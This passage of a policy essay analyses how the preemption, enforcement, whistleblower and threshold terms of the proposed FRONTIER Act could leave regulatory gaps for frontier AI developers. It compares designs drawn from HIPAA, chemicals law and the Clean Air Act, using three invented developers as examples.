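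The argument continued under the new wording. New York requires banks to pay interest on money that homeowners set aside with them for taxes and insurance. Bank of America claimed that federal law exempted it, and an appeals court agreed without examining how much the requirement interfered with the bank's business. In 2024, fourteen years after the reform, the Supreme Court unanimously sent the case, *Cantero v. Bank of America*, back to the appeals court to apply the test Congress had written.

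## Enforcement and preemption terms that would prevent a gap

Congress narrowed the OCC's rule only after six and a half years and a financial crisis. The gaps in the July text of the FRONTIER Act should be easier to avoid, because most of them come from specific words and dates that the drafters can still change. The drafters have to decide how much state law survives, when federal law displaces the rest, who can enforce the federal duties and which developers owe them. They could borrow wording that Congress has already tried in federal laws on medical privacy, chemicals and car emissions.

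### A federal floor

The simplest way to prevent a gap is to leave stricter state laws in force. Three House members took this approach in the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which they outlined on 19 November 2026. The act would require frontier developers to produce safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

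A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues rank it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as the strongest federal AI legislation so far. Schiff's bill would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Neither of these bills nor Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act preempts stronger state laws. All three would still have to get past a president who has asked Congress to displace state AI laws.

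Federal medical privacy rules have set a floor for state law for more than twenty years. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), they override a contrary state law unless that law protects patients' privacy more strictly. A California hospital therefore follows the federal rules and any stricter state rules.

The floor has also let states protect people whose health data HIPAA doesn't cover. The federal rules bind insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the firms that handle records for them, but usually not companies whose apps collect health data directly from users. Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 to cover such companies. If Congress wrote its AI law as a floor, a state could likewise regulate Cedar, the invented developer just below the federal computing threshold.

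Such a clause needs careful wording. The car safety statute in *Geier* preserved common-law suits, but the Court still held the airbag claim preempted. A dependable floor would provide that federal law displaces state law only if a developer cannot obey both. It would also need to define "stronger". HIPAA's regulations treat a state law as stricter if it gives patients more privacy or more access to their records, but in AI more disclosure is not always safer. A state law that made developers publish their full tests on biological weapons would inform the public but might also help an attacker.

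The burden of a federal floor falls mostly on large developers, which would have to track federal law and every stricter state law. The best objection is that a floor might never pass, because it offers industry no relief from state laws in return for accepting a federal regulator.

### Matching preemption to federal duties

Congress could instead bar a state from imposing a duty on a developer only if federal law already imposes the same kind of duty on that developer. This is a stricter form of the one-for-one exchange that Bullock favours. The July text leaves gaps at companies like Alder and Cedar because it matches state and federal duties by subject but not by developer.

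The 2016 reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act has more exact preemption terms. It lets states keep a reporting or monitoring requirement for a chemical if federal law does not already require the same information. Where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has restricted a chemical, states lose their power over the hazards and uses that the agency considered, but they can still act on those it did not.

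The equivalent clause in a federal AI law would stop California from requiring a second safety framework from Birch, which would already have to produce one under federal law. California could still require a framework from Alder, which would have no such federal duty. The clause would have to refer to "that developer" and "that duty", because preempting state law on the whole subject would also stop California from requiring a framework from Alder, which would recreate the gap.

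Courts would have to decide when two duties are of the same kind. A state rule requiring developers to review their frameworks every quarter looks like a stricter version of the federal yearly review, so the clause would displace it. A rule requiring them to test their models for election interference looks like a different duty. Congress could reduce disputes by listing the provisions of the California, New York and Illinois acts it meant to displace, although it could not list laws that states had not yet passed.

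A weak federal duty could also displace a strong state one. The three state acts contain a possible safeguard: they accept compliance with a federal rule in place of their own only if the two are comparable. Congress could borrow that test and suspend a state duty only when the federal one is at least substantially equivalent.

The strongest argument against matching is that Congress may have exempted small developers on purpose. In *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for regulating the handful of companies at the frontier and proposing to "leave the rest of the ecosystem alone". If states could regulate everyone below the federal thresholds, the smallest companies would face the most varied rules while the largest followed a single standard, an odd result for a law that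 gives small firms lighter duties. Congress could avoid this by naming the developers it wants nobody to regulate, which would at least make the gap a decision voters could judge.

### When preemption starts and ends

The July text would block state rules at once, before most federal duties began, and its most demanding duty has no fixed starting date. That duty would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization within a year after the under secretary of commerce for AI security first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". The House of Representatives text sets a 180-day deadline for the licensing rules but none for the first licence. If no organization ever qualified, the largest developers would never have to undergo that assessment, and states could not require a substitute.

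Such a delay is plausible. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for the agency that would have run its system, but the July text includes no general funding and mentions the creation of the under secretary's post only in a definition. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises this weakness. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so the supply of auditors may grow faster than the office.

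Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to preemption starting immediately. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but also asked Congress not to preempt state laws "until their federal replacements are ready". A clause that suspends each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect would solve this problem. The under secretary could publish the date so that developers and states would not dispute it.

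HIPAA shows why the start date of preemption matters. Congress passed the act in 1996 and gave itself three years to write detailed privacy protections. It missed the deadline, so the Department of Health and Human Services wrote them, and most hospitals and insurers did not have to comply until April 2003. State privacy laws stayed in force for those seven years because preemption depended on the federal rules. If the 1996 act had preempted state laws immediately, patients in many states would have had less protection while they waited.

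The 2016 chemicals law takes a middle course. Generally, a state can restrict an existing chemical until the EPA either restricts it nationally or finds that it poses no unreasonable risk. But once the EPA defines the scope of a risk evaluation, states usually cannot impose new restrictions until the evaluation is finished. Manufacturers wanted this pause, which creates a temporary gap. The pause ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or misses its deadline, at most three and a half years away, so a slow agency cannot keep the states out indefinitely.

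The federal law could also include a clause ending preemption of a particular duty if Congress repealed the federal version, a court struck it down or its authorization expired. The state would not need to pass its law again, because a preempted law stays on the books and becomes enforceable once preemption ends.

The June draft limited both preemption and its audit section to three years, but equal periods can still leave a gap. If both had started at enactment, state audits would have been banned for all three years, while the department would have spent part of that time writing rules and licensing auditors.

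Delayed preemption would make developers follow state law while they prepared for federal law, although the two overlap enough that the extra work would be modest. A more serious objection is that an agency could prolong the dual system for years by working slowly. But the largest companies would have a reason to want the federal rules finished, since they would get no relief from state law until then. Under the July text, they would get that relief on the first day and would not have that reason.

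### Waivers for stricter states

Congress could also set a ceiling and let some states apply for permission to exceed it. The Clean Air Act does this for new cars. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards but made an exception for California, which already had some. The EPA must waive the ban if California reasonably judges that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones. The agency can refuse only on limited grounds, such as a finding that California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards, but only without changes, so carmakers have had to meet at most two sets of rules.

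An AI version could let states that had enacted frontier laws by a certain date apply for waivers, and let other states copy any rule that received one. States could then respond to dangers that Congress had not foreseen, and developers would not face fifty standards. Giving a few states a power that the others lack raises a fairness objection, but in 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to California's special status.

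Waivers are less secure than the statute suggests. The EPA refused California a waiver for greenhouse gas standards in 2008 and granted it the next year. The agency withdrew part of a later waiver in 2019 and restored that part in 2022. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions cancelling three waivers, including one for the state's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035.

Congress had passed the resolutions by simple majorities under the Congressional Review Act, a law for overturning recent agency rules, even though its own auditors had concluded that a waiver was not a rule. California and ten other states sued the same day. The three waivers have no effect unless a court restores them, and the act bars the EPA from reissuing them in substantially the same form without new legislation. The resolutions did not repeal the waiver provision, so California can still apply for waivers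 for other standards.

A waiver would be weakest when a state needed it most, because the state would be asking the federal government to approve an AI rule that it had declined to adopt itself. The state would probably have to apply to the Commerce Department, whose commitment to AI safety Bullock doubts. Congress could make approval automatic after six months unless the department rejects the application on listed grounds, and could exempt waivers from the review act. Even then, a floor or a matched clause would protect states better, since neither depends on an official's consent.

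### State attorneys general as enforcers

A nationwide duty can still leave a gap if nobody enforces it. When Trahan's office published the June draft, it promised that state attorneys general "would retain authorities to enforce these standards", according to Roll Call. The FRONTIER Act keeps that role and adds a procedure for it. For example, the attorney general of Illinois might suspect that Birch has published a safety framework and then ignored it.

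She must first opt in, under regulations that the under secretary may write. She can then receive developers' incident reports to the federal government and their regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Birch must also send her a redacted copy of its yearly compliance audit within 30 days of receiving the audit.

If the audit supports her suspicion, she can sue for an injunction and for the bill's daily penalties. Before filing, she must send her complaint to the US attorney general and the under secretary, unless advance notice is not feasible. The US attorney general can join the case, be heard on any issue and appeal.

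If the federal government then sues over the same violations, a court must suspend her suit on those points. She can resume it only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. The bill is also meant to stop her from suing if the federal government sues first. A second opt-in covers the largest developers. It gives her the verification organizations' assessments, lets those organizations refer violations to her, and allows her to sue under a similar procedure.

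Congress created a comparable procedure for medical privacy in 2009. Connecticut's attorney general brought the first case under it the next year, after the insurer Health Net lost a disk drive holding the records of about 446,000 state residents. The company settled for $250,000, or about 56 cents per resident. The maximum penalties in the FRONTIER Act are much higher.

The July text would still let federal officials block the states in two ways. First, the bill requires the under secretary to write most of its main rules within 180 days but makes rules on how states opt in optional. If the under secretary never wrote those rules, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in and that none could sue. Congress could remove the doubt by letting a state's attorney general opt in by letter.

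Federal officials could also file a weak case and settle it cheaply. If a court approved the settlement as a final judgment, it would probably count as a binding resolution, which would end the state's case. Congress could require the judge to hear from the states before approving a settlement, or limit the suspension to six months unless the federal case was moving forward.

Both changes would give federal officials less control over a federal law. The best objection to state enforcement is that fifty state attorneys general, most of them elected, could enforce one standard in different ways, and few of their offices have staff who can judge a safety test. Sending sensitive incident reports to more offices would also make a leak more likely. Even so, relying on the US attorney general alone would be riskier, because the FRONTIER Act permits federal suits against developers but doesn't require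 them. In 1965, by contrast, Congress ordered the attorney general to sue over the remaining poll taxes "forthwith".

More enforcers cannot make up for a duty that the bill leaves out. The bill requires the largest developers to respond in writing when a verification organization finds their precautions inadequate, and the organization must then give an opinion on the response. But the bill sets no direct penalty for failing to fix the problem. A state attorney general could sue a company that sent no response, but might have no case against one that promised to do almost nothing. A clear duty to correct serious deficiencies by a set date would solve this.

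### Private suits and whistleblowers

Congress could also let private citizens enforce the act. That would help if neither federal nor state officials were willing to sue, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people need a concrete injury to sue for damages in federal court, even if a company has broken a federal statute. Someone who was merely worried that Alder had no framework could not sue.

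Private suits can also cost far more than the legislature intended. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints without consent. In 2023 White Castle, a restaurant chain, estimated it might owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers who had scanned their fingers to use its computers. The legislature reduced this liability the next year. For AI, it would be safer for Congress to preserve ordinary tort suits by people a model has injured and leave penalties for missing documents to public officials.

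Employees are a better source of early warnings. The June draft protected AI whistleblowers, but only those who reported violations of federal law. Bullock considered this section nearly useless because state laws already protect those people. He prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which also covers reports to the government of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. A company could create such a danger without breaking any law.

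Trahan's office had signalled that it might strengthen the whistleblower section, but the bill introduced in July had none. California's protections for employees of AI companies would probably remain in force under the bill, because section 9 concerns reports and disclosures by developers, not by their staff. An engineer in a state without such a law would have less protection.

Adding Grassley's standard would help most with companies like Alder, which would have no auditor under the bill and might keep its best model private. Developers could reasonably worry that an employee who misjudged a risk would reveal trade secrets or security flaws. Protecting only disclosures to designated officials would address most of that concern.

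### State bodies and movable thresholds

Naming state agencies and universities in the act would settle whether it covers them, but the US attorney general would also need clear authority to sue them. A state attorney general usually defends the state's own agencies and is unlikely to sue one. The size tests also fit public bodies badly, since a state laboratory might spend heavily on AI and have no revenue in the ordinary sense.

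Private companies can fall outside the same tests, because a large frontier developer must meet both. If meeting either one were enough, Alder would qualify through its spending and would owe a framework and a yearly audit whatever its revenue. The manufacturer with high revenue and a small AI budget would owe them too. The change would also cover some modest companies that had trained one frontier model, and a yearly audit could be a real expense for them. Congress could exempt them by raising the revenue threshold.

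The under secretary must review the computing threshold at least every two years but can only raise it, and any change takes at least 180 days to apply. At the rate of progress Epoch AI estimated, after those two and a half years a model could match today's models trained with 10^26 operations using about one-thirteenth of the computing. At the same rental price, the chip time would cost roughly $5 million instead of $70 million. Replacing "increase" with "increase or decrease" would let the under secretary lower the threshold as less computing is needed.

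The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* replies that Congress can rewrite the model-size threshold when it becomes outdated. That would keep an important decision with elected representatives and protect small developers from an overeager official. But Congress has been slow to act on AI, and the threshold could become outdated within one or two years. As a compromise, Congress could let the under secretary lower the threshold by no more than a factor of ten at each review, and only after publishing evidence that smaller models had become dangerous.

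### The three developers compared

The table applies three types of preemption to Alder, Birch and Cedar. It assumes that the federal duties and thresholds are unchanged from the July text, and that a state requires frameworks, yearly audits and incident reports from every developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations. The table's ceiling bars every state safety rule on AI developers, so it is stricter than section 9.

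| | Floor | Ceiling | Matched scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Federal transparency and incident reports; state framework and audit | Federal transparency and incident reports only | Federal transparency and incident reports; state framework and audit |
| Birch | All its federal duties, plus any stricter state terms | Its federal duties only | Its federal duties only |
| Cedar | State framework, audit and incident reports | No duties | State framework, audit and incident reports |

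Alder and Cedar would have the same duties under a floor as under matched scope. The two designs differ only for Birch, which already owes the federal government every duty the state wants to impose. The choice between them therefore depends mainly on how far Congress and federal officials can be trusted to regulate the companies the federal law covers. Under either design, Alder and Cedar would have these duties only if a state had passed a law imposing them.

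### Terms that both sides could accept

Supporters of a single standard would say matched scope still leaves too much to the states. Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" when he introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to Ripon Advance. A company in Cedar's position might face different framework and audit rules in several states, and any of them could change how it trained a model it sold everywhere. It would then face another set when it crossed the federal threshold.

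Congress could meet much of this objection by letting states extend the federal duties, in identical terms, to developers that the federal act leaves out. The Clean Air Act similarly lets states copy California's car standards, and the 2016 chemicals law lets them enforce requirements identical to the EPA's. California could then make Cedar publish a framework, but only one that followed the federal rules, and other states would have to accept the same document. The July text contains no such clause. Adding one would stop states from experimenting with better rules for small developers.

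That clause, combined with delayed preemption and state enforcement, would give each side much of what it wants. Large developers would have one set of duties, and no company's state duties would end before the federal ones began. State attorneys general would keep their enforcement role. There is some evidence that narrower preemption can win over critics. Bullock, who had opposed the June draft, called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", although the quotation comes from a collection of praise that Trahan's office published.

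Supporters of a floor would still have to give up states' power to demand more than Congress does from the largest developers, whose models are probably the most dangerous. The June draft's three-year limit on preemption would be a reasonable concession in return. If the federal system worked, Congress could use evidence from the first audits to renew preemption. Otherwise, the states would recover their powers without having to win another vote.
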